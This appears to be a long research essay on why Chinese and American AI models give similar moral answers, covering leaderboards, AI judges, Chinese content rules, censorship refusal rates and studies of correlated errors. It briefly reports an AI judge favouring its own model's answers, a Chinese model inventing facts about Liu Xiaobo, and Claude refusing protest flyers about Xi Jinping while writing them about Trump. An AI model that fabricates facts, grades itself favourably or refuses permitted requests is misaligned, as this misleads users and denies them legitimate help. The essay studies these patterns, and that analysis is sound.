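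Picking model versions by their Arena rank pushes assistants toward what voters prefer, though much less strongly than training on the votes does. This would make Chinese and American assistants similarly obliging and slow to refuse, which works against harmlessness training. Wang, Lin and colleagues found in their work on preference models that anonymous voters also prefer long answers with lists and headings. Such leaderboards can better explain why assistants from different countries sound alike than why they share views on punishment.

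Many developers now use a language model to judge benchmark answers. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a study of AI research assistants, evaluates them with Gemini 3.1 Pro on one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro on another and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a third. The first benchmark grades reports on qualities such as insight and readability, so its results depend on how Gemini scores those qualities. Chinese and American developers who tune their systems to that benchmark would be moving them towards the kind of report that Gemini scores highly.

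AI judges also seem to favour their own answers. In *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 rated how well answers by three Chinese models met the user's goal. Across three prompt styles, it gave DeepSeek's answers an average of 4.95, near the top of the scale, compared with 4.10 for Qwen's and 3.99 for Kimi's. The study calls this substantial self-serving bias, but without human ratings of the same answers, one can't tell how much of the gap is due to bias rather than better answers.

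The judge marked down two other Chinese models, so the bias, if real, isn't based on nationality. Agreement between the blocs depends on whether their developers use the same judge. If a Chinese and an American company both tune their models to score well with Gemini as the judge, those models will tend to converge. Models that judge their own outputs, as DeepSeek's now does, may keep whatever differences they started with.

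### Chinese tests of values

Chinese researchers have built their own values tests. Haslett and colleagues mention Flames, a Chinese-language benchmark with published results for 14 Chinese models. It combines general principles of harmlessness with a moral category that covers Chinese values such as harmony. A company that selected models by their scores in the moral category would make them less like American models on some questions, but selecting by the rest of the test would move them towards the same idea of a harmless assistant.

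RMB follows its American sources more closely. Its harmlessness prompt has an AI judge apply criteria that come almost entirely from Anthropic. Developers can use RMB to choose between reward models, and a Chinese company that relied on this part of it would be selecting for an American company's definition of harm, even if every researcher, annotator and model involved were Chinese.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), from Peking University, differs more in how it treats refusals. It rates harmlessness from −3 to 3, and a bare refusal always gets 0. A response earns a positive score only if it gives some reasoning or tries to steer the user away from harm. FORTRESS, by contrast, scores responses on whether they refuse. Selecting by the *Safe RLHF-V* scale would favour an assistant that lectures or persuades, though it would still try to prevent harm.

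DeepSeek also tests its models on Chinese users' needs. *DeepSeek-V4* reports a blind comparison on 30 professional tasks in Chinese, in which annotators rated the model's work at least as good as Claude Opus 4.6's in 63% of cases. DeepSeek says its model follows Chinese professional conventions, such as the standard numbering of headings. Tests like these, and those required by Chinese law, give Chinese developers targets that American developers don't have. The published tests mostly cover facts, writing and office work, so Chinese models could still agree with American ones on questions of value such as divorce.

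### The objection from mathematics and coding

Most of the shared tests measure mathematics, coding or the use of software, and one can object that getting better at these has little to do with ethics. Ivison and colleagues' finding that preference data about mathematics barely changed their assistant's safety score, from 91.8 to 91.9, supports this objection. However, the dataset had only about 7,000 examples, and a safety score doesn't measure moral views.

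Two studies offer some evidence that selecting models for ability changes their values, but neither shows that it does. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences grow more alike as their MMLU scores rise, which is only a correlation. Tang and Yen found that attitudes to harm can pass from one model to another through correct answers about science, though the student models learned from a teacher's text, not from a test score.

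Tests of ability could still matter indirectly, by leading developers to the same sources. Ivison and colleagues' assistant got its best average over 11 tests, mostly of ability, when trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of GPT-4's judgements. Hugging Face chose the same dataset for a small model after similar trials. Two developers could thus independently choose to train on GPT-4's judgements because doing so raised their scores. They could come to share a teacher model in the same way. If Claude's worked solutions improve a Chinese model's coding results, its developer will want more of them, and the model will also learn any values they convey.

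## Chinese content rules, data and annotators as separate inputs

Chinese developers work with inputs that American developers lack or use much less. They must satisfy Chinese content rules, and they have more Mandarin text, more Chinese users, and annotators trained in Chinese law. If these inputs strongly affected a Chinese model's moral answers and the answers still resembled those of American models, that would support independent convergence.

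### What the rules require

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on August 15, 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, and exempt models not offered to the public there. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values". The Communist Party officially lists twelve of these values, including patriotism and harmony but also freedom, equality and integrity. The article bans content that incites subversion, encourages separatism or harms the nation's image. It also requires companies to prevent discrimination and respect others' physical and psychological well-being.

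A company whose service could influence public opinion must assess the service's safety and file its algorithms with the authorities. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, 611 services had completed registration by November 2025.

The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, turned these broad demands into tests in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003. Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu helped draft it. SAMR and SAC followed with a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which DeepSeek helped draft. The national standard took effect on November 1, 2025, and kept the 31 risks from TC260-003, which fall into five groups.

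| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum number of test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets | 100 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy | 140 |
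| Failing the needs of specialised services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless content in medicine or finance | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, but the whole bank must contain at least 2,000, so companies have some freedom over the rest. They also need two smaller banks to test when the model refuses.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample for manual testing | Pass mark |
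|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of every risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 90% pass mark is fairly lenient. If only 400 of the 2,000 questions concerned socialist values, a model could fail half of those and still pass, provided it got everything else right. The refusal test is stricter. The pass marks also apply to what the model itself writes, so a company can't meet them just by adding a filter that deletes bad answers.

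A model also cannot refuse every question about China, because the questions it should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A company therefore has a reason to teach its model acceptable positions as well as refusals. This may help explain why the Qwen model that researchers trained on Claude's answers still called Taiwan part of China.

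Most of the other groups list risks similar to those American companies want their models to avoid. None of the 31 risks directly concerns divorce, euthanasia or casual sex, although the ban on obscenity and the clause on "other content prohibited by laws" could be read to cover them. The discrimination list names gender but not sexual orientation, and ends with an open category for other types. The standard therefore doesn't clearly require or forbid the tolerance of homosexuality that Chinese models expressed in the moral surveys.

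In 2026, the government mostly added to these rules rather than changing them. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* records 48 new services that completed their filings in January and February, still under the 2023 Measures. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* explains that in March, regulators told organisations whose AI work poses ethical risks to set up ethics committees. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first stage of an enforcement campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules.

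The rule change most relevant to ordinary morality concerns AI companions. New rules that took effect on July 15 impose content restrictions, safety assessments and anti-addiction measures on services that offer continuing emotional interaction. Companions that talk with lonely users about their marriages cover many of the same topics as moral surveys. But the rules came too late to affect the models in the 2025 surveys.

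### Refusals on Chinese politics

Chinese and American models differ most clearly on political questions. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. The topics included protests, dissidents, ethnic minorities and Taiwan.

When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused at different rates. Baichuan's refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some Chinese answers also withheld or invented facts. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

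Pan and Xu tested whether Chinese models refuse more because they learned from censored text or because their developers had fewer resources. They asked the questions in both Chinese and English, and the language affected refusals less than whether the model was Chinese. They also looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that people can discuss openly in China, and found a much smaller gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models. A general weakness in the Chinese models would have affected those questions too.

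ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate of the four Chinese models and was the only one released before the 2023 Measures took effect. This is consistent with the Measures causing the refusals, but one model from one company is weak evidence, and Pan and Xu caution that their comparison doesn't establish causation. Still, the rules target these subjects and the gap is large, so deliberate compliance is the most plausible main cause.

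### Chinese-language text

Mandarin text in training data is harder to assess because companies say little about what they collect. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (Wang, Jo and Mimno, 2025) looks for signs of it in the performance of six Chinese and four Western open-weight models, all fairly small, on 21 languages and language variants.

One of their measures, information parity, compares how well a model predicts an English sentence with how well it predicts a translation:

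information parity = NLL(English sentence) / NLL(translation)

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is higher when a model assigns lower probability to a text. If the NLL is 50 for an English sentence, 60 for its Mandarin translation and 200 for its Uyghur translation, dividing the English NLL by each translation's NLL gives a parity of 0.83 for Mandarin and 0.25 for Uyghur, so the model handles Mandarin nearly as well as English and Uyghur much worse.

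Across the languages, the average scores of the Chinese and Western models correlated at about .93, both before and after post-training. On a reading test in 17 languages, the correlation was .98 before post-training and .99 afterwards. The main exception was Mandarin, where the Chinese models did better. The Chinese models were also good at French and German but, like the Western models, did badly on languages of China's minorities. Most models in both groups couldn't identify Uyghur, and Meta's Llama 3 was the best at identifying it.

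Wang and colleagues consider this consistent with common benchmarks and shared training resources. Some Chinese developers report using a common source, Common Crawl, which is a public archive of web pages. It supplied 80% of the pretraining data for 01.AI's Yi and most of the web pages for InternLM, another Chinese model.

However, the correlations are weaker evidence of shared data than they look. The web contains far more French than Uyghur, so two companies that gathered text independently would build models with similar strengths and weaknesses across languages. The results suggest that Chinese and Western developers train on languages in similar proportions, apart from extra Mandarin in China. They don't show whether the developers use the same documents, or what views of marriage or punishment the Mandarin documents contain.

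Chinese regulation also allows companies to train on foreign text, though under TC260-003 they should combine it reasonably with domestic text. An earlier version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), required more foreign-language content, according to its translators at Georgetown University. Companies must reject any source in which illegal or "unhealthy" information exceeds 5%, and TC260-003 bars them from training on information that China blocks. These limits could remove a lot of political writing but leave English-language advice about divorce.

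American models also learn from Chinese text. A *Nature* study found that versions of GPT and Claude could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state media at rates between 3% and nearly 10% (Osmonbekov 2026, in *Fortune*). The researchers then trained Llama 2, which had seen little or none of this material, on 6,400 state-scripted news items. The retrained model gave the more Beijing-friendly answer nearly 80% of the time. Chinese text can therefore change a model's political positions, but it is a separate input only to the extent that Chinese companies use more of it or use different texts.

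### Chinese annotators and users

Annotators could bring in Chinese moral views more directly, since they judge which answers are good. The national standard requires companies to train annotators in the relevant laws and test them before they start work. At least one reviewer must approve each item of safety data. For data that teaches a model ordinary tasks, companies need only check samples, and the data should have qualities such as accuracy and objectivity. An annotator comparing two pieces of advice about an unhappy marriage would therefore get little guidance from the state and might rely on personal judgement.

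Many of these annotators probably work in China. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that Chinese developers consider data from domestic suppliers relatively poor and often prefer to make their own. ByteDance and Alibaba can use in-house labelling teams. Lambert also saw no hint that the top levels of government influenced technical decisions, which suggests that the state largely lets companies decide how to train a model to pass the tests.

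Nobody seems to have compared the moral views of models trained on Chinese annotators' judgements with those of models trained on American ones, so it is unclear how much difference the annotators make. Their influence may also be shrinking, since DeepSeek now uses its model to grade much of the model's own output.

Chinese users are also a largely separate group. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude there. The national standard lets companies train on what users type if they keep records of users' permission and offer an easy way to opt out. Users can also complain about illegal content, and when a company finds such content it must correct the model, for example by retraining it. These complaints would mostly reinforce the existing rules. Training on users' approval of ordinary advice could teach models wider Chinese values, but there are no public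 figures on how much companies use this approval or which answers it rewards.

### The argument from contrast

The difference on politics suggests an argument against independent convergence. Chinese models answer differently from American ones when their developers have a reason to give them different positions. On divorce or casual sex, which no specific rule covers, they answer much like American models. The argument is that if answers differ where inputs differ, similar answers probably come from similar inputs.

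The political evidence shows that developers can change what models say, so capable models don't all have to give the same answers. But a refusal doesn't necessarily reveal a model's values, because a model that refuses to discuss a protest may have no view of it, or may have a view that its developer has taught it not to express. Stock answers praising the government's position are closer to expressing values, though they may also reflect a rule for one subject more than a general outlook.

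The contrast is also less clear than it first appears, because American models sometimes behave as though Chinese restrictions applied to them. Osmonbekov describes tests by Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for protest flyers about China's leader, Xi Jinping, but produced all five about President Trump. The Board ran these tests from Australia, so Chinese law did not apply.

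Even on ordinary moral questions, which the rules don't mention, the inputs differ. Chinese developers use more Mandarin text than American developers do, and many probably use Chinese annotators. An advocate of convergence can point out that the models agree despite these differences, but a sceptic can reply that English text and American models' outputs may have more influence than the Chinese inputs. One can't choose between these explanations without knowing how much each input contributes.

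A more basic weakness is that independent convergence predicts the same contrast. If capable models tended towards certain moral views on their own, they would agree where developers left them alone and differ where developers intervened. The effect of the evidence on the odds is

odds after = odds before × P(contrast | shared source) / P(contrast | convergence)

Suppose the contrast had a 90% chance of appearing if the agreement came from shared sources, and an 80% chance if it came from convergence. For someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely, seeing the contrast should raise the probability of shared sources from 50% to only 53%. The real chances are unknown, but there is little reason to think they differ much from each other.

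The rules may produce some of the agreement between Chinese and American models. Chinese regulators want models to avoid discrimination and harm to health, and American companies want much the same. If the Chinese demand arose without American influence, the resulting agreement would be independent, but it would show that regulators and companies want similar things from a public chatbot. That is less interesting than finding that capable models themselves tend toward similar values.

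### Agreement under contrary pressure

Agreement between Chinese and American models would be better evidence of convergence if it survived training that pushed against it. Chinese rules require "core socialist values", but the standard defines violations mainly in terms of politics, security and public order. A Chinese model's tolerance of divorce or casual sex doesn't clearly conflict with any of these, so the rules put little pressure on it.

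When researchers question models in Chinese and tell them they are Chinese, the models' answers still lean towards American ones. This prompting does push against that lean to some extent, but it is a short instruction rather than training. *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation in which models including Qwen2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet put truth above loyalty in 93% of dilemmas. This too would be strong evidence of convergence only if someone had trained the Chinese models to put loyalty first.

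Even surviving contrary training would not be enough if the training was weak. Suppose a base model calls divorce acceptable nine times in ten, and its developer rewards the opposite answer. Under the post-training formula given earlier, with β set to 1 and a reward difference of d, the odds that the finished model calls divorce acceptable are

odds = 9 × exp(−d)

With a difference of 1, the model would still call divorce acceptable 77% of the time because its initial leaning was so strong. With a difference of 3, this would fall to 31%. It would therefore be surprising if a model kept its original position after the stronger training, but after the weaker training it might only have inherited that position.

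In experiments with stronger training, models mostly shift in the direction they are trained. When Bhatia and colleagues used DPO to push a small Llama model towards supporting or opposing immigration, it moved about equally far each way. A strong pull towards one side might have produced a larger difference. Resistance to PPO would not be evidence of convergence, because PPO keeps a model close to its starting point regardless of the direction of training.

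No clear case has turned up of Chinese and American models still agreeing on a value after strong training against it. On Chinese politics, where that training is strongest, much of the agreement disappeared. An advocate of convergence can fairly object that politics is a poor test, since capable models might converge on honesty or compassion without converging on the status of Taiwan.

A fairer test would use those broader values. Researchers could pretrain one model on mostly Chinese text and another on mostly English text, with no overlap between the two datasets and no AI-written text in either. They could then train some copies of each model towards compassion and others away from it, with equally strong rewards. If training away from compassion changed both models less than their starting views predicted, that would be much better evidence of independent convergence than the present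 surveys.

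## Similarity in models' errors and open-ended answers

Companies disclose so little about their training that outsiders often have to look for signs of a common source in what the models write. Shared mistakes are more useful for this than shared correct answers, just as a teacher has more reason to suspect copying when two students both write that 17 × 23 is 371 than when both write the correct answer, 391.

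Two unrelated models can also give the same answer because it is correct. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two independent models that each get 90% of questions right will agree on at least 81% of them. For two models that each get half right, the minimum is 25%. Capable Chinese and American models would therefore agree on most factual questions even if they had no source in common.

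A shared mistake is stronger evidence of a common source than a shared correct answer, but it isn't proof. Two people who have never met may both believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, because that mistake is easy to make. A test for a common source should therefore measure how much more often two models share mistakes than independent models would.

### Shared mistakes on two leaderboards

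Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The questions came from versions of MMLU, the test of general knowledge, and the models' answers came from two leaderboards, websites that rank models by their test scores.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong options were chosen at random |
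|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 0.423 | 0.127 |
| Stanford's HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face, and 97.5% of pairs on HELM, agreed more often than they would by choosing at random. But some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even models that err independently can agree more often than that. Suppose that the three wrong options on a HELM question attract 75%, 15% and 10% of each model's errors. Two models that err independently would then choose the same wrong option with probability 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10², or about 0.60, which is the average the researchers found. The average alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the models have a common source.

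The differences between pairs of models are more useful. On Hugging Face, agreement was 0.066 higher for two models from the same company and 0.076 higher for two with the same architecture, after adjusting for accuracy, size and other features. On HELM, where the researchers had no consistent information on architecture, agreement was only 0.022 higher for two models from the same company.

On HELM, accurate models from different companies share more mistakes than average models from the same company. The fitted equation gives two models of average accuracy an agreement of 0.60 if they come from different companies and 0.62 if they come from the same one. Agreement rises to 0.74 for two models from different companies that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy adds only 0.05.

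The architecture result is hard to interpret because models with the same architecture label can also share weights. Hugging Face labels models by their software design, so "Llama" covers DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter chat model, which DeepSeek pretrained itself, as well as many models that other developers made from Meta's weights. Most of the models labeled "Qwen2" also appear to be adaptations of Alibaba's. Much of the 0.076 may therefore come from reused weights, so it doesn't show that two companies' models will make the same mistakes if they share only a design.

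Shared mistakes can also point to an undisclosed link between models. Palmyra X v3, from the American company Writer, and Google's text-unicorn gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Those questions numbered in the thousands and made up about 22% of the test. The researchers know of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two models, but such a close match can't plausibly be a coincidence. For comparison, the figure was 97% for two Llama models, one of which appears to be a version of the other that can also read images.

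### Correcting for accuracy

Goel and colleagues measure similarity in a way that removes the agreement two models owe to being accurate:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

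expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option and n is the number of options. The first term covers cases where both are right, and the second covers cases where both happen to choose the same wrong option.

Suppose two models agree on 80% of four-option questions. If each is right 80% of the time, the expected agreement is 65% and the similarity is 0.42. If each is right half the time, the expected agreement is 33% and the similarity is 0.70. The same raw agreement is much stronger evidence of a connection when the models are weaker.

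The researchers applied this measure to 130 models, which they sorted into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. On both tests, the similarity of models' mistakes rose strongly with accuracy, and the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Alternative designs such as Mamba did not seem enough to make mistakes more diverse, which suggests that the transformer design isn't the main cause of the similarity.

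The researchers left out pairs of models from the same developer to keep distillation and repeated training of one model from distorting the result. This doesn't rule out distillation between companies. If a Chinese company trained its model on GPT-4's answers, the two would still count as models from different developers.

Errors in the tests may also contribute to the trend. If the answer key is wrong on a question, two good models can both give the true answer and be counted as making the same mistake. Suppose the key is wrong on 3 questions in 100. Those questions could account for a quarter of the apparent mistakes of a model marked wrong 12 times, but less than a tenth for a model marked wrong 40 times. Correcting for accuracy doesn't remove this problem.

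Even so, the trend weakens one argument for independent convergence. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences grow more alike as the models become more capable, and advocates can say that capable models are discovering the same values. But genuine mistakes also seem to grow more alike with capability, so growing similarity can come from something other than better judgement, such as overlapping training data.

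AI judges could help spread shared mistakes. As Kim and colleagues explain, a judge without an answer key accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake itself. In Goel and colleagues' tests, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's. If a developer trains a model on such grades, that model will learn some of the judge's mistakes.

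### Correlated forecasts

Models also make similar mistakes when they predict events. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. He defined the error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The three models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average. He cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

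This overstates how dependent the models are, because both models' errors are measured against the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters guess independently about events that happen half the time, and their probabilities vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors would still correlate at about 0.86, since both guess too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't. The comparison with people is meaningful only if researchers calculated the human figures the same way.

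All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias. Spiro suggests that models inherited such biases from human writing. Before ChatGPT, human forecasters had a similar pattern of errors across subjects, although he could compare only five. All three models are American, so the study can't show whether Chinese models share the bias.

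In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested two Chinese models, Qwen2.5 and GLM-4, along with Meta's Llama 3.1 and a model from Mistral. The models chose between a true and a false answer to questions about popular misconceptions, rather than forecasting real events. The researchers measured how correlated the models' errors were.

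| Runs compared | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|
| Two runs of Mistral | 0.83 |
| Two runs of GLM-4 | 0.68 |
| Two runs of Qwen2.5 | 0.61 |
| Two runs of Llama 3.1 | 0.59 |
| Runs of two different models | 0.40 |

Errors from different runs of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. The researchers calculate that ten copies of a model with errors this closely correlated are equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Errors from different models correlated at 0.40, but chance variation within each run lowers that figure. Dividing it by 0.68 corrects for this and gives a correlation of about 0.58 between the models' underlying tendencies. Some of that similarity must arise because any model trained on human writing is prone to certain misconceptions.

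Begin and colleagues did not separate same-country pairs from cross-country pairs. With four models there would be one Chinese pair, four pairs of a Chinese and a Western model, and no American pair.

Their main claim is that preference training makes errors more correlated. They compared versions of the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 before and after DPO, which trains directly on preferred and rejected answers. The correlation between runs rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter model. In another pair of models trained on UltraFeedback, it rose from 0.18 to 0.64, but the earlier version did little better than guessing.

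These comparisons are between runs of the same model, so they show that DPO makes a model more consistent with itself, not that it makes a Chinese model more like an American one. Greater consistency could still make two models look more alike, as it may have done in Mazeika and colleagues' study. If the models' underlying tendencies remain correlated at 0.58 and each model's consistency rises from 0.56 to 0.80, the measured correlation between them will rise from 0.32 to 0.46. Someone who compared models' moral answers before and after preference training could mistake this rise for convergence.

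### Answers to open-ended requests

Many requests have no correct answer, so when two models respond to them alike, it can't be because both are correct. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 such requests from real conversations with chatbots, such as asking for a metaphor about time or a motto for a social media page. They collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They used an OpenAI model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity.

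Jiang and colleagues found that answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81 with GPT-4o and 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our". The researchers say they haven't established the cause, but suggest that developers in different regions may share data pipelines or that AI-written text may have got into the training data.

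Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores lack a suitable baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to different requests, which is about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score far higher, because they share a subject and much of their vocabulary.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity between pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. To separate the ideas, they either had a language model label the idea in each answer or had an algorithm group the answers by their embeddings. The typical similarity was 0.70 with the labelling method and 0.72 with the grouping method. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs passed 0.8, the threshold that Jiang and colleagues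 had treated as a sign of convergence.

Some of the original effect remains. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of pairs passed the threshold even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the share for different ideas. But the 61% comes from repeated answers by the same model, so it is evidence that models repeat themselves and provides little evidence about whether different models converge.

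Neither group has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people online, but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. A baseline matters because people may converge too. A river appeared in 80.5% of the metaphors for time from Schaeffer and colleagues' sample of 15 American models, and in 90.2% of those from the original researchers' 43 open-weight models. The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models may just be reproducing a human habit.

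The habit also depends partly on the prompt. With the plain request, the most common idea accounted for 48% of classifiable answers across twelve subjects. This fell to about 34% when the researchers asked for startling imagery or told the model to avoid the obvious choice, though more of the answers could not be classified.

### Pairs within and across the blocs

Jiang and colleagues did not compare Chinese and American models as groups, but they published the similarity of every pair of models. The table covers one model from each of four American and two Chinese companies.

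| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B | Gemini 1.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.751 | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.769 | 0.754 | | | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.724 | 0.713 | 0.721 | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.814 | 0.760 | 0.776 | 0.734 | |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.790 | 0.745 | 0.768 | 0.713 | 0.795 |

The average similarity is 0.74 for the six American pairs, 0.76 for the eight Chinese-American pairs, and 0.80 for the single Chinese pair. Without Gemini, which is the least similar to the others, the American pairs average 0.76 and the Chinese-American pairs 0.78. On this measure, a Chinese and an American model are, on average, at least as alike as two American ones. GPT-4o is more similar to both Chinese models than to any of the other three American models.

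The missing baseline matters less for this comparison, because every pair answered the same requests, but it does affect how to interpret the scores. Claude's and Gemini's answers, at 0.71, are about as similar as two answers that express different ideas, while the score for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 is well above that level.

A specific link between GPT-4o and the Chinese models would explain this pattern better than a general tendency for capable models to give the same answers. A general tendency would probably make Claude and Gemini about as close to GPT-4o as DeepSeek-V3 is. The Chinese developers may have trained on GPT's outputs, as American agencies allege for DeepSeek-V3, or on web pages written partly with ChatGPT.

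Style is another possible explanation. Jiang and colleagues note that OpenAI's models and the Qwen models sold through Alibaba's paid service also resemble many models from other families. These models may write in the most common assistant style, while Anthropic's and Google's models may have more distinctive styles. All the requests were in English and came from people talking to GPT-4, so they may favour subjects and formats that suit that model. Six models are also too few to support a general claim about the two countries.

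Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for mistakes. It would test whether Chinese and American models share fewer mistakes than American models from different companies do, after adjusting for accuracy and reused weights. This would be easy to do, because Kim and colleagues have released their HELM data, which covers 71 models, 12 of them Chinese.

### Judgements without an answer key

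Even a clear result on mistakes would be only indirect evidence about values. If a Chinese and an American model both say that divorce is acceptable, there is no agreed answer key to check whether they are both right or both repeating the same error. The open-ended requests don't solve this problem. In the larger collection that Jiang and colleagues drew on, 58% of requests involved creative writing, while questions that depend on values and controversial questions each made up less than 3%.

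Similarity in mistakes can also make two models' values look more or less independent than they are, because models can be independent on one subject and not on another. Models trained on the same chemistry textbooks could share mistakes about chemistry and still disagree about divorce. Models that share only a grader for their advice could agree about divorce and still make different mistakes about chemistry.

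Researchers could test how well shared mistakes predict moral agreement by giving the moral surveys to many of the models on a leaderboard. If pairs of models that share few mistakes agreed about divorce as closely as pairs that share many, the shared mistakes and the moral agreement would probably have different causes.

Researchers can also measure errors against human opinion instead of an answer key. Kim and colleagues had 20 Western models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and rated some of the pairs themselves. They counted any difference from their own ratings as an error, though they acknowledged that such judgements are subjective. For two typical models from different companies, these differences correlated at about 0.65.

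Researchers could do the same with moral surveys by measuring how models' answers differ from people's. Haslett and colleagues found that models' answers on loyalty and authority were unlike those of either Chinese or American respondents. If Chinese and American models differ from both populations in the same direction, ordinary opinion in either country can't easily explain it. Such a difference would be the closest moral equivalent of a shared mistake, though it could also arise because developers in both countries want the same kind of assistant.

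## How far shared inputs weaken the inference

Shared mistakes can show that two models have a source in common, but not which source. Some possible sources could have contributed much more than others to agreement on moral questions, and those weaken the case for independent convergence much more.

### Ranking the shared inputs

The table ranks the inputs by how much they weaken the inference for flagship models like those in the 2025 moral surveys, most damaging first. Reused weights come last because their importance depends on which models a study includes.

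| Shared input | Did both blocs use it? | Can it carry values? | Does agreement follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American models' answers and grades | Documented for smaller models, alleged for Chinese flagships | Yes, above all through advice and grading | Attitudes to harm can pass between model families, but nobody has tested moral surveys |
| Stated goals, such as harmlessness | Yes | Yes, but mostly broad ones | Fits the high care scores, no experiment |
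| Preference datasets | Documented for smaller models, mostly unknown for flagships | Yes, if the paired answers express different values | Yes for opinion data, little sign of it for ordinary data |
| Benchmarks | Yes | Indirectly, when developers select by score | No direct evidence |
| Researchers | Yes, for part of the staff | Possibly | No evidence |
| Transformer design | Yes | At most a slight tendency | No evidence |
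| Training algorithms | Yes | No, but they can magnify a preference | Only if the preferences already agree |
| Reused weights | Common among open models, not known for the best-known surveyed ones | Yes, nearly all of them | Very likely where developers reuse them |

American models' answers and grades come first because they are the only input with a fairly strong case on all three questions. The answers also reach developers who never query an American model, through web pages that people wrote with ChatGPT. The case has gaps, since most of the exchanges Anthropic described were about coding.

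Stated goals rank second, ahead of preference datasets, because large companies in both countries say that they train for harmlessness, whereas nobody has shown that two flagship models learned from the same preference dataset. One could argue for the reverse order, because the experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which the same opinions shifted Llama, Qwen and OLMo in the same direction, is better evidence than anything available for stated goals. If DeepSeek and OpenAI bought their moral comparisons from one supplier, preference data would rank first.

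Stated goals do less damage than their position suggests, because developers would probably have adopted some of them, such as harmlessness, without any borrowing.

Chinese and American models also share ordinary web text, which could influence them more than everything in the table. It remains the simplest explanation for the models' tolerance of casual sex.

### A worked probability

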